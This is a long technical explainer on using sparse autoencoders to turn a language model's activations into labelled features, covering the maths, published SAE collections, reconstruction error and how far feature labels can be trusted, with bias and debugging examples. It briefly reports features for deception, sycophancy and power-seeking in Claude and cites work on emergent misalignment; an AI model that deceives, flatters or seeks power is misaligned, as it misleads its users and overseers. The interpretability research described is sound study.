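# Using sparse autoencoder features to analyse language model responses, detect bias and debug failures

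## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what is it meant to reveal?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal numbers as a short list of active "features". Many features fire (take a value above zero) on text about one recognisable thing, such as a bridge, a programming error or a particular language, so people can name them. Researchers run a prompt or an answer through the model and the autoencoder, then use the features that fire to investigate why the model answered as it did, including whether it relied on someone's race or gender and where a wrong answer came from. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside a model as well as its outputs.

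### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers, and uses the result to predict the next token. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation vector. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, has 36 layers, and each vector contains 4,096 numbers, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026).

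Each layer has two main parts. Attention carries information from one token's position to another, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. Both parts add their result to the vector without replacing it, so after any layer the vector equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the shared channel through which the model's components exchange information, which is why researchers usually attach autoencoders there.

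### Why single neurons were hard to read

Interpreting a model's internal state one number at a time is difficult. Early work found some neurons (single units inside an MLP) with one clear meaning, but many others are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. In Inception v1, an older image-recognition network, one neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. There is even less reason to read single numbers in the residual stream, because nothing in the model's design distinguishes one coordinate from the rest, and a concept may lie along any direction.

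The explanation that most SAE researchers adopted relies partly on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model stores a concept as a direction in the space of activation vectors, and that the further a vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. An activation vector h is then roughly a weighted sum, h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where each d is a concept's direction and each a is that concept's strength.

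Under the superposition hypothesis, the model also uses many more directions than it has dimensions. A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A model can therefore represent more concepts than it has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly, which does little harm as long as only a few concepts are present at once. Each neuron would then respond slightly to many directions, which would explain the odd mixtures of concepts it responds to.

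In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition can arise in small artificial networks. They thought it was likely to occur in real models too, but were much less sure that the geometry and learning dynamics they had observed would carry over. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove that a model uses superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show with an example. Their model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and receives four equally common kinds of input, each followed by its own token. If the neuron turns on for only one kind, the model predicts that kind's token perfectly but splits its probability evenly among three tokens for the others, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron turns on for two kinds, the model always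 splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though the model has no superposition.

The linear hypothesis also has exceptions. Barez and colleagues list representations that are nonlinear or that span several interacting subspaces, and call the hypothesis a "useful approximation" for some settings. They also cite recent work that finds the MLP's wide inner layer more interpretable in its original form.

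### How the autoencoder works

If activation vectors are sums of a few directions from a large set, it should be possible to recover that set from a big enough sample of vectors. This problem is called sparse dictionary learning, and neuroscientists studied it in the 1990s using natural images. An SAE addresses it with comparatively little compute and can handle billions of vectors.

The encoder expands an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, one per feature. A sparsity rule keeps nearly all of them at zero, either by penalising activity during training or by setting a fixed limit on how many features can be active. The decoder holds one direction for each feature. It rebuilds the vector by multiplying each active feature's direction by that feature's strength and adding the results. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to bring the rebuilt vector as close to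 the original as the sparsity rule allows. The remaining difference is the reconstruction error. For Qwen3-8B, the autoencoders in *Qwen-Scope* expand 4,096 numbers into about 65,000 features and keep only the 50 or 100 largest.

Ordinary autoencoders constrain how they represent data by passing it through a narrow middle layer. A sparse autoencoder has a middle layer wider than its input, so it constrains the representation by letting only a few units be active for each input.

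A "feature" here is one unit of the autoencoder together with its direction. Many papers call this a "latent" instead. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) prefer "latent" in *Gemma Scope 2* because "feature" can also mean a concept that the model itself supposedly represents, which the learned direction may not match.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) passed the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge" through Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet and looked at which sparse autoencoder features were most active on the token "Bridge". The top five were features for the Golden Gate Bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, words in phrases involving "Golden Gate", "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

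Researchers do not tell an SAE to look for particular concepts, such as bridges, so it may turn up something they had not thought of. This is its main attraction over a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to detect one concept chosen in advance. But neither reconstruction nor sparsity measures meaning. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) gives the extreme case of an infinitely wide autoencoder with a single active unit, which could rebuild every vector perfectly and reveal no structure. After training, researchers usually have another language model read passages on which a feature fires and write a short label for it.

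### From small models to Claude and GPT-4

Researchers had tried dictionary learning on language models by 2021, and an early report on sparse autoencoders followed in 2022. The approach became popular after two papers appeared in the autumn of 2023. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked mainly on the residual streams of two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They had a language model describe each feature and then tested how well the description predicted where the feature would activate. Sparse autoencoder features scored better on average than single coordinates or the directions that older statistical methods find, though the advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last.

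A month later Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic decomposed the 512 neurons of a one-layer model into dictionaries of up to 131,072 features and studied one set of 4,096 in detail. They took no position on whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description".

These models were tiny, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial one. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues showed that it could. They trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was active on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the autoencoder's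 training data contained only text. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

The dictionary was far from complete. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were "dead", meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Claude could list every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them.

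The features that drew the most attention concerned bias, deception, sycophancy, power-seeking and biological weapons. Templeton and colleagues warned readers not to "read too much into the mere existence of such features". Knowing about lies, being able to lie and lying are different things, and a model trained on a great deal of fiction and news will have some representation of treachery. For example, features for destructive AI and consciousness fired when people asked Claude about itself. They note that a harmful-AI feature might be active while the model explains that its training makes it harmless. They also say that their work does not show that any feature is useful for safety, only that many plausibly could be.

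OpenAI followed in June 2024 with an autoencoder of 16 million features for GPT-4. Gao and colleagues used the fixed limit on active features described above, and with some changes to training they cut the share of dead features to 7%. When they replaced GPT-4's own activation vectors with the rebuilt ones, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing budget, so the active features leave out a good deal that GPT-4 uses.

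### What is publicly available

Training a full set of autoencoders takes a lot of compute, so most researchers start from a published collection. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested a fairly representative selection of those in use in November 2026: Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 from Google, Llama Scope, Qwen-Scope, and OpenAI's older set for GPT-2.

Gemma Scope 2 is the broadest of these. It covers every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both the base and chat versions, with up to about a million features per autoencoder at selected layers. It also includes transcoders, which imitate what an MLP computes instead of rebuilding a vector. The original Gemma Scope, for the Gemma 2 models, is still available. Llama Scope covers Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. *Qwen-Scope*, from May 2026, covers all layers of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5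 models, but most of its autoencoders are for base models. A second Alibaba group trained a set for the chat versions of three Qwen3 models and promised to publish the weights (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*).

Newcomers can explore features without running an SAE themselves by using Neuronpedia, a public website. They can look up a feature by number, search the labels, see the texts on which a feature fires, and steer a model, which means adding or subtracting a feature's direction while the model writes. Neuronpedia's *gemma-3-27b* page has these tools for the largest Gemma 3 model. As of 2026, the site also offers natural language autoencoders, which are pairs of language models in which one turns an activation vector into a written description and the other turns the description back into a vector.

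The interpretability company Goodfire released a chat interface for steering Llama-3-8B in 2024. It deprecated the demo and the API in February 2026, according to a notice on the announcement. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that the team behind the largest collection has made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

### Three questions to keep apart

The Qwen Team describe a debugging case in which a Qwen3 model received an English prompt and mixed Chinese into its answer. They ranked the features by how strongly they fired on the faulty answer and found a Chinese-language feature near the top. When they suppressed that feature while the model wrote, the Chinese disappeared. They take the feature to explain the failure, and that may well be right, but the explanation combines claims about what the model represents, what caused its output, and what the feature's label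 means, and each can be true without the others.

The active feature is decent evidence that the model represented something about Chinese, though this is unsurprising because the answer already contained Chinese characters. An inactive feature would have been weaker evidence that the model represented nothing about Chinese. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) caution that an inactive feature does not mean the information is absent, because information about a concept may be split among several features or captured by a more specialised one.

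A feature can be active without driving the output, since a model represents many things that don't affect its next token. In one example from Templeton and colleagues, only three of the ten most active features were also among the ten whose removal changed the answer most. Suppressing a feature, as the Qwen Team did, is a better test of its influence than reading a list of active features. However, Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish between features that predict sentiment, features that can steer it, and features the model itself uses to determine it. A successful edit shows that changing a feature can change the output, but the unedited model may have produced its answer through a different mechanism.

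Somebody chooses a feature's label after looking at examples of text that activate it, and the label can be misread. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude labelled "Gender bias awareness". It fires on passages that discuss the balance of men and women in professions, such as a remark that female nurses far outnumber male ones. Someone who saw this label in the feature list for a hiring decision might conclude that the model had discriminated, when the feature could have fired because the text discussed discrimination.

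## How is a text turned into a list of active features?

To list the features behind a response, a researcher needs the text, the language model, and an SAE trained for one of the model's layers. The tokeniser splits the text into tokens, the model processes them, and the researcher's code copies each token's activation vector from the chosen layer's output. The SAE's encoder turns each vector into a list of feature activations. A response of 1,000 tokens and an SAE with 65,536 features give a table of 1,000 rows and 65,536 columns, almost all zeros. The researcher then reduces the table to a single row for the whole text, ranks the features, and compares the result with that of a control text.

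*Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) applied these steps to hospital discharge summaries. The researchers ran each note through chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 and took the vectors from a middle layer (layer 12 in the smaller model). They encoded these vectors with an SAE of about 16,000 features and kept each feature's highest value in the note. This produced a table with one row per patient and one column per feature, which they searched for features associated with the patient's recorded race.

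### Encoding one activation vector

Write x for the activation vector of one token. The encoder first computes a score for every feature:

z = W_enc x + b_enc

Each row of the matrix W_enc is one feature's encoder direction. A feature's score is the dot product of x with that direction, plus a bias. A sparsity rule then sets most of the scores to zero, which leaves the feature activations f. The decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

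x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the features' directions in activation space. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise a loss, averaged over a very large sample of vectors:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S(f) is a penalty for having active features, and λ sets how much it counts. Published SAEs mostly use one of three sparsity rules:

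| Rule | Activation of feature i | Penalty S(f) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | zᵢ if zᵢ is above 0, otherwise 0 | sum of the activations (L1) |
| TopK | zᵢ if it is among the k largest scores, otherwise 0 | none |
| JumpReLU | zᵢ if zᵢ is above a learned threshold θᵢ, otherwise 0 | number of features that fire (L0) |

Templeton and colleagues used ReLU for Claude 3 Sonnet. They multiplied each activation in the penalty by the length of the feature's decoder direction, because training could otherwise lower the penalty just by shrinking activations and lengthening directions. The penalty grows with the strength of each activation, so it pushes every activation below the value that would best reconstruct the input. TopK, which Gao and colleagues used for GPT-4, needs no penalty, but it keeps the same number of features for every token, regardless of how much there is to represent.

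Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced JumpReLU in *Jumping Ahead*. A feature's score is often slightly positive even when its concept is absent, and ReLU lets these false positives through. Lowering the bias would remove them, but it would also reduce every genuine activation by the same amount. JumpReLU instead sets scores below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The threshold is hard to train because a small change to it usually doesn't change which features fire, and so gives no gradient. They therefore estimate the gradient from the scores in a narrow window around the threshold.

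A small example shows the arithmetic. Take an activation vector with only three numbers, x = (2, 1, −0.5), and an SAE with four features whose encoder directions are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Every bias is −0.5 and every JumpReLU threshold is 1. The scores are:

- z₁ = 2 − 0.5 = 1.5
- z₂ = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5
- z₃ = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.5
- z₄ = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1

Only the first and third exceed the threshold, so the activations are 1.5, 0, 1.5, 0. If the decoder directions are the same as the encoder's and the decoder has no bias, the rebuilt vector is

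x̂ = 1.5 × (1, 0, 0) + 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.4, 1.2, 0).

The error, x − x̂, is (−0.4, −0.2, −0.5). Its squared length is 0.45, compared with 5.25 for x, so by this measure the SAE failed to rebuild 8.6% of the vector.

Feature 2 is off even though x has a component of 1 along its direction. Feature 3 points partly the same way and carries that information instead, so someone who looked only at feature 2 would wrongly conclude that the information was missing. Features 1 and 3 also overlap, so the first coordinate comes out as 2.4 instead of 2. The −0.5 in the third coordinate is lost because activations can't be negative and this SAE has no feature pointing the other way.

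TopK with k = 2 would give the same list here. ReLU would add feature 2 with an activation of 0.5. Lowering every bias to −1 would remove feature 2 from the ReLU list, but it would also reduce the two remaining activations from 1.5 to 1. JumpReLU avoids this reduction.

### From a table of tokens to one list

Suppose the text has a second token, with the vector (0, 1.8, 0). The same SAE gives it a single active feature, number 2, at 1.3. To get one list for the whole text, the researcher can take each feature's maximum over the tokens or its mean:

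| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Second token | 0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Vectors averaged first, then encoded | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 0 |

The last row shows an easy mistake, which is to average the two activation vectors before encoding them. The average belongs to neither token, and features 1 and 2 disappear because neither now reaches its threshold. *Untangling an AI model's semantic associations* describes this error and a second one, which was to include the blank padding tokens that bring short texts up to a common length. With both errors, the analysis found almost no features specific to one kind of text, such as Python code or web addresses. With both corrected, it found one for each of the seven kinds at every layer tested. This is weak evidence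 about language models, since it comes from an exploratory forum post that covers 70 short texts and one small model, GPT-2.

The maximum catches a feature that fires on only one word of a long document, such as a single mention of a patient's ethnicity. It also tends to be higher for long texts, which contain more words that could activate any given feature. The mean gives more weight to features that stay active throughout, and a single mention counts for a tenth as much in a text ten times as long. With either method, the texts being compared should be of similar length.

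A ranked list of features from one text is hard to interpret, because many of the top features would appear for almost any text in the same language and format. Comparing the text with a control helps researchers filter these out. The control might be the same prompt with one detail changed, or another model's answer to the same question. With many texts in each group, researchers can calculate how often each feature fires in each group and rank features by the difference, as Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) did in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*.

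Very weak activations should carry little weight in any of these rankings. Templeton and colleagues found that text that strongly activated a feature nearly always matched their interpretation of it, but text that activated it weakly matched much less often. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks.

### Which tokens, and which model's vectors?

A researcher often starts with a response that a model wrote some time ago. Even if nobody saved the activation vectors then, the researcher can recreate them, apart from rounding, by feeding the prompt and the saved response back through the model. This works because each token's vector in an ordinary language model depends only on that token and the ones before it. The weights, the system prompt, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, and the tokens must all be the same as in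 the original run. If the researcher leaves out the prompt, the vectors will differ. Rounding seems to be a minor concern. When Google switched both Gemma 2 and its autoencoders from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, the effect on Google's measure of reconstruction quality was negligible.

The choice between prompt tokens and response tokens matters more. Features on the prompt show how the model represented the question, and the response can't affect them. Features on the response reflect both the question and the response so far. The model predicts each token from the vector at the position before it. If a loan assistant writes "denied", the features that were present when the model predicted that word are on the preceding token. The features on "denied" itself show how the model represents the word after producing it.

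The SAE may be less accurate at some token positions than at others. Google found that the error of its residual-stream autoencoders was close to zero for the first few tokens, then rose with position and gradually levelled off. The feature list for a long response is therefore somewhat less faithful than the list for a short prompt.

All of this requires running the model that wrote the response, which outsiders cannot do with a closed commercial model. They can instead pass the text through a different model that has an SAE. Jiang and colleagues call this second model a "reader". They used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, with an SAE of 65,536 features at layer 50, to process the answers of other companies' models, including xAI's Grok-4.

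When a model encodes its own response with the original prompt in place, the features describe vectors that it computed while writing. These features are candidates for what influenced the answer, though they may have had no influence on it. When a different model reads the finished text, the features describe how that reader model represents it. They can show that one model's answers contain more hedging than another's, but they can't reveal a factor that affected the writer model's answer and left no trace in the words. For example, if Llama's feature for race fires on an answer by Grok, then Llama's representation of the text includes something about race, but how Grok arrived at the answer remains unknown. Jiang and colleagues state explicitly that they use reader-model features to interpret the data, not the model that produced it.

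### Layer, width and the number of active features

The same text gives different lists at different layers. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer because they expected to find abstract features there. Gao and colleagues went five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, hoping to find many features before the model became too specialised in choosing the next token. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes this specialisation at one model's final layer, where 114 features raise or lower the chances of sets of tokens beginning with the same letter. A concept such as gender is easier to find in the middle layers, and a search that finds nothing at one layer is worth repeating at others. Activation vectors can also be many times longer at one layer than at another, so raw activations from different layers are not directly comparable.

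A wider SAE rebuilds vectors more accurately with the same number of active features. It also tends to split one feature of a narrow SAE into several specialised ones. A feature for legal language, for example, might split into separate features for contracts, court rulings and statutes. Each would fire on fewer texts, so a researcher who tracked only one would miss texts that activate the others. Google notes that wide SAEs do not always use their extra capacity for new concepts, and that it is unclear whether this makes them more or less useful in practice.

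Allowing more features to be active also improves reconstruction, but it can make the list less stable. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and checked whether a feature that fired on a text also fired on a paraphrase of it. For rare features, the chance fell from about 65% when 32 features could be active to about 50% when 128 could. The width of the SAE made almost no difference. A rare feature's activation is often just above the cut-off, where a slight change in wording can cause another feature to displace it. Of the activations nearest the cut-off, 94% vanished under paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest above it. Some rare features may track wording rather than meaning, and those should change when the text is paraphrased. Even so, a researcher who finds that a feature fires for one phrasing and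 not another should try several more before drawing a conclusion.

At the other extreme, some features fire on a large share of all tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that TopK and JumpReLU produce more features that fire on over 10% of tokens than an earlier design did, and that people find these features harder to interpret. In an SAE with 131,000 features, fewer than 80 (less than 0.06%) were this frequent, but such features appear in the lists for many different texts. Discarding them all as noise would be a mistake, because 21 of the 114 first-letter features fired on more than 10% of tokens, and these made up a fifth of all such frequent features at that layer. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues added a training penalty on frequent features, which eliminated every feature above 10%. In older collections, comparison with a control text usually filters out frequent features,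 because a feature that fires on everything also fires on the control.

Even two SAEs trained with identical settings can produce different lists. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs that differed only in their random seed. In five of the models tested, 47% to 63% of features had a close match in another run.

### Using a base model's SAE on a chat model

Companies first train a base model to predict text and then train it further to hold conversations and follow instructions. Many published SAEs were trained on the base model, while the responses people want to explain come from the chat version. Ahsan and Wallace used base-model SAEs on Gemma's chat models. OpenAI did the same with GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), using an SAE of 2.1 million features with 64 active per token. The activation vectors still come from the model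 that wrote the response, unlike when a reader model is used, and only the SAE comes from the base model.

On average, SAEs trained on a base model also work well on its chat version. Researchers test this by replacing the chat model's vectors with the ones the SAE rebuilds and measuring how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. Google did this on 1,024 responses written by the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, and the base-model SAEs hurt prediction almost as little as SAEs trained on the chat model itself. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that, for the smaller Gemma 2, the same SAE added 0.863 to the prediction loss of the base model and 0.886 to that of the chat model. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words instead of writing strictly from left to right. It reports good transfer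 at five of the six layers tested and a clear gap only at the deepest.

An average over all tokens can hide the loss of features that chat training introduced. Google found that its base-model SAEs looked worse when it measured how accurately they rebuilt the vectors. Its researchers suggested that chat training reweights old features and adds some new ones that matter little for predicting most words. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares how well the two kinds of SAE rebuild the direction that Gemma uses when it declines a request. The cosine similarity between the original and rebuilt directions was 0.98 for SAEs fine-tuned on chat data and 0.86 for the base versions, although their overall prediction losses were similar.

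For questions about refusals, safety or tone, an SAE trained on the chat model is the better choice where one exists. McDougall and colleagues made the chat versions in Gemma Scope 2 by taking the base-model SAEs and training them further on responses that the chat models had written to real user prompts, so researchers can compare the two versions feature by feature.

### How much does the reconstruction miss?

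In the worked example, the SAE missed 8.6% of the vector. Real SAEs often miss more. Researchers measure the gap either as the share of variance in the vectors that the SAE fails to explain, or as the increase in the model's prediction loss when the rebuilt vectors replace the originals. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) gives the second measure for JumpReLU autoencoders at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

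| Active features per token | 4,096 features in total | 16,384 features | 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 20 | 0.579 | 0.450 | 0.378 |
| about 40 | 0.365 | 0.280 | 0.241 |
| about 80 | 0.221 | 0.195 | 0.168 |
| about 640 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.010 |

An increase of 0.195 means that the model gives the correct next token about 18% less probability than before, on a geometric average. With 640 active features the increase almost disappears, but a list of 640 features per token is no easier to read than the 2,304 numbers it replaces.

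Papers often convert these figures into "loss recovered", which compares the damage with that caused by setting the whole vector to zero. The SAE with 16,384 features and about 80 active recovers 97.4% on this scale. High scores are easy to get because zeroing the vector damages the model so badly. Gao and colleagues point out that their GPT-4 autoencoder recovers 98.2%, yet this same autoencoder reduced GPT-4 to the level of a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

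The share of variance can mislead too. In many models, a few tokens, often including the first in the text, have enormous values along one direction of the residual stream. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows that this direction can account for up to 99.9% of the variance, so an SAE that reconstructs it well gets an excellent score even if it reconstructs the other directions poorly. One set of SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% of the variance in the other directions unexplained. The dominant direction also makes the features that look most important the least reproducible, because an SAE can build that direction from many different combinations of features. In the paper's five worst-affected models, only 5–11% of the 50 features whose removal does the most damage have a match in another training run.

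This affects some published collections more than others. For Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained share is about twice as high outside the dominant direction as it is overall. For Qwen-Scope, it is about 99 times as high if the test includes the extreme tokens, which the Qwen Team left out of training, and almost the same if the test excludes them. These extreme tokens make up only about 0.8% of all tokens, so the simplest precaution is to drop them before reading the feature list.

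An SAE's accuracy also depends on the kind of text. Google's SAEs degraded the model's predictions least on a collection of formulaic mathematics problems and most on the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament, probably because they were trained mostly on English text. A feature list for a response in Finnish or Portuguese may therefore be less complete than one for the same response in English.

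Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the error, the part of the vector an SAE fails to reconstruct, has a good deal of structure and is not just random noise. They studied autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and tried to predict the error from the original vector with a linear formula. The formula explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error itself, depending on the SAE, and between 70% and 95% of the variation in its size. They infer that there are large regions of activation space that the SAEs mostly fail to learn. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones, so switching to a wider dictionary is unlikely to help with a token that a narrow one describes badly.

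The linear formula could not predict part of the error. In the middle layers, this part stayed about the same size in wider SAEs with the same number of active features. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on it, the features were harder to interpret than those from the predictable part. The unpredictable part still raised the language model's prediction loss, and the increase was proportional to the size of that part. Gao and colleagues had earlier found signs that some error would remain however wide the SAE was, and suggested that activation vectors may contain structure or noise that a sparse list cannot capture.

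*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses a vector that combines one strong cue, which lies along a single direction, with further variation spread evenly over many directions. It proves that a TopK SAE keeps the cue, which takes up only one place in the list of active features, but can recover only a small fraction of the other variation. If the number of places stays fixed, that fraction shrinks towards zero as the number of directions grows. A feature list is therefore much better at registering something the model represents in one direction than something it spreads thinly over a thousand.

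## How far can a feature's label be trusted?

Another language model usually writes a feature's label by describing texts on which the feature fires, and the description may be poor. Even a good label can mislead if the feature fires on only some instances of the concept, or if an SAE trained from a different random start would not contain the feature.

### How labels are made

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open-source labelling pipeline and released labels for several Gemma and Llama SAEs with Neuronpedia. They ran the model over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature they chose 40 snippets of 32 tokens, marked the tokens on which it fired, and listed the activation strengths. They then asked Llama 3.1 70B for a short description of the pattern. They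 estimate that labelling a million features this way costs about $200. The short snippets suit most features but hide any pattern that depends on a longer stretch of text.

The choice of snippets can change the label substantially. One Gemma feature fires on words such as "buffer". When the pipeline showed the labelling model only the snippets with the strongest activations, the model described something that separates or protects one thing from another. When the pipeline drew snippets from the whole range of activations, the label also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and predicted the feature's activity much better.

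Sampling more widely can also make a label worse. For another feature, a label based on the strongest examples described food, often leftovers, and was 89% accurate in tests. A label based on examples from the whole range of activation strengths vaguely described tokens near prepositions and articles, and did little better than guessing.

### What the scores measure

To score a label, researchers give it to a second model and test how well that model can predict the feature's activity. Three methods are common. These are the median scores that Paulo and colleagues report for labels written by Llama 3.1 70B:

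| Method | The scoring model's task | Real labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Decide whether the feature fires anywhere in a snippet | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked tokens in a snippet are ones on which the feature fires | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Simulation | Predict the feature's strength on every token | 0.29 | −0.02 |

Detection and fuzzing scores are accuracies on equal numbers of activating and non-activating snippets, so guessing gives about 0.5. Simulation scores are correlations between predicted and actual activation strengths. Simulation is the oldest of the three methods and costs at least five times as much as either of the others. A stronger labelling model doesn't seem to help much. Labels written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by people had almost the same detection and fuzzing scores as Llama's.

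A label can score well on one test and poorly on another. One feature's label, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scoring model identified verbs such as "is" when they were marked, but could not predict which passages would activate the feature. The detection score is more relevant to explaining why the feature fired in one passage and not in another.

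Both tests are also easier than they look, because the non-activating snippets are usually chosen at random. Suppose a feature fires on "bank" only in the financial sense. Few random snippets contain the word, so the label "the word bank" would score nearly as well as the correct one. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite work in which many labels could not distinguish a feature from others with similar directions.

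A single accuracy figure also combines two error rates. Someone who sees a feature fire on a response wants to know how often the label fits when the feature fires. An accuracy of 0.74 could mean that the label correctly excludes 95% of the non-activating snippets but fits only 53% of the activating ones. The label would then be wrong nearly half the time the feature fires.

Labels made from a feature's strongest examples tend to be less reliable for its weaker activations. Paulo and colleagues divided each feature's activations into ten bands by strength and tested labels on all of them. Labels based on the strongest examples were better at rejecting non-activating snippets, but their accuracy fell faster in the weaker bands. Overall, they scored 0.73 on fuzzing, slightly below the 0.77 for labels based on all ten bands. This difference would vanish in a test that used only the strongest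 activations. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a label is accurate when the feature fires at a tenth of its maximum, as many features in an ordinary response do.

### When the text comes from another domain

Labels also depend on the texts used to produce them. Ahsan and Wallace noticed this when they applied Gemma's SAEs to hospital notes. Feature 14880 in layer 12 of the smaller model was labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" on Neuronpedia, where its strongest examples were about replacing items such as drives. In the hospital notes, it often fired on mentions of aortic and mitral heart valve replacements.

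They relabelled the features using the notes themselves. For each feature, they gave Llama 3.1 70B the ten passages that activated the feature most and ten that did not activate it. They then scored the new label by detection, using activating passages from the top, middle and bottom thirds of the feature's activation range. The vehicle feature's new label was medical procedures and replacements, often involving valves or other devices. A feature labelled as highway development, which fired on the word "bypass", was relabelled as blood flow and access to blood vessels. Another feature's label changed from stock management to administrative work in patient care.

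The original vehicle label was reasonable for web text and the new one is reasonable for hospital notes, but the feature may respond to something more general that neither label captures, such as replacing a worn part. Relabelling makes the list more useful for hospital notes, but the new label may fail just as badly on legal contracts. The new labels are also still less reliable at low activations, because the model that wrote them saw only the ten passages with the strongest activations. Even a label that is right in both domains can omit something important. In the hospital notes, a feature for African-American identity also fired on cocaine use and incarceration.

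### When a feature misses its own concept

A feature may not fire every time its concept is present, even if its label accurately describes the texts that activate it. One reason is splitting, in which a wide SAE divides a concept among several features. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one feature in a Gemma SAE for tokens beginning with a lowercase "l" and another for a capital "L". Splitting like this causes few problems for someone who finds both features.

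They also identified a less obvious problem, which they called absorption. A feature appears to track a general concept but fails to fire on some examples because a more specific feature fires instead. They studied first letters because the correct answer is always clear. In layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, feature 6510 fires on tokens that begin with "S". Its F1 score, which combines the share of its activations that are correct with the share of S-words it catches, was 0.81. Yet it did not fire on "short", although the model can spell the word and a probe trained on the same vectors classified it correctly.

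Another feature, number 1085, fired instead. It responds to variants of the word "short", and its direction contains a small component of the "starts with S" direction. That component is about a fifth as large as in the main feature, but feature 1085 fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of first-letter information. Setting feature 1085 to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other feature did. After the researchers took the "S" component out of its direction, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect.

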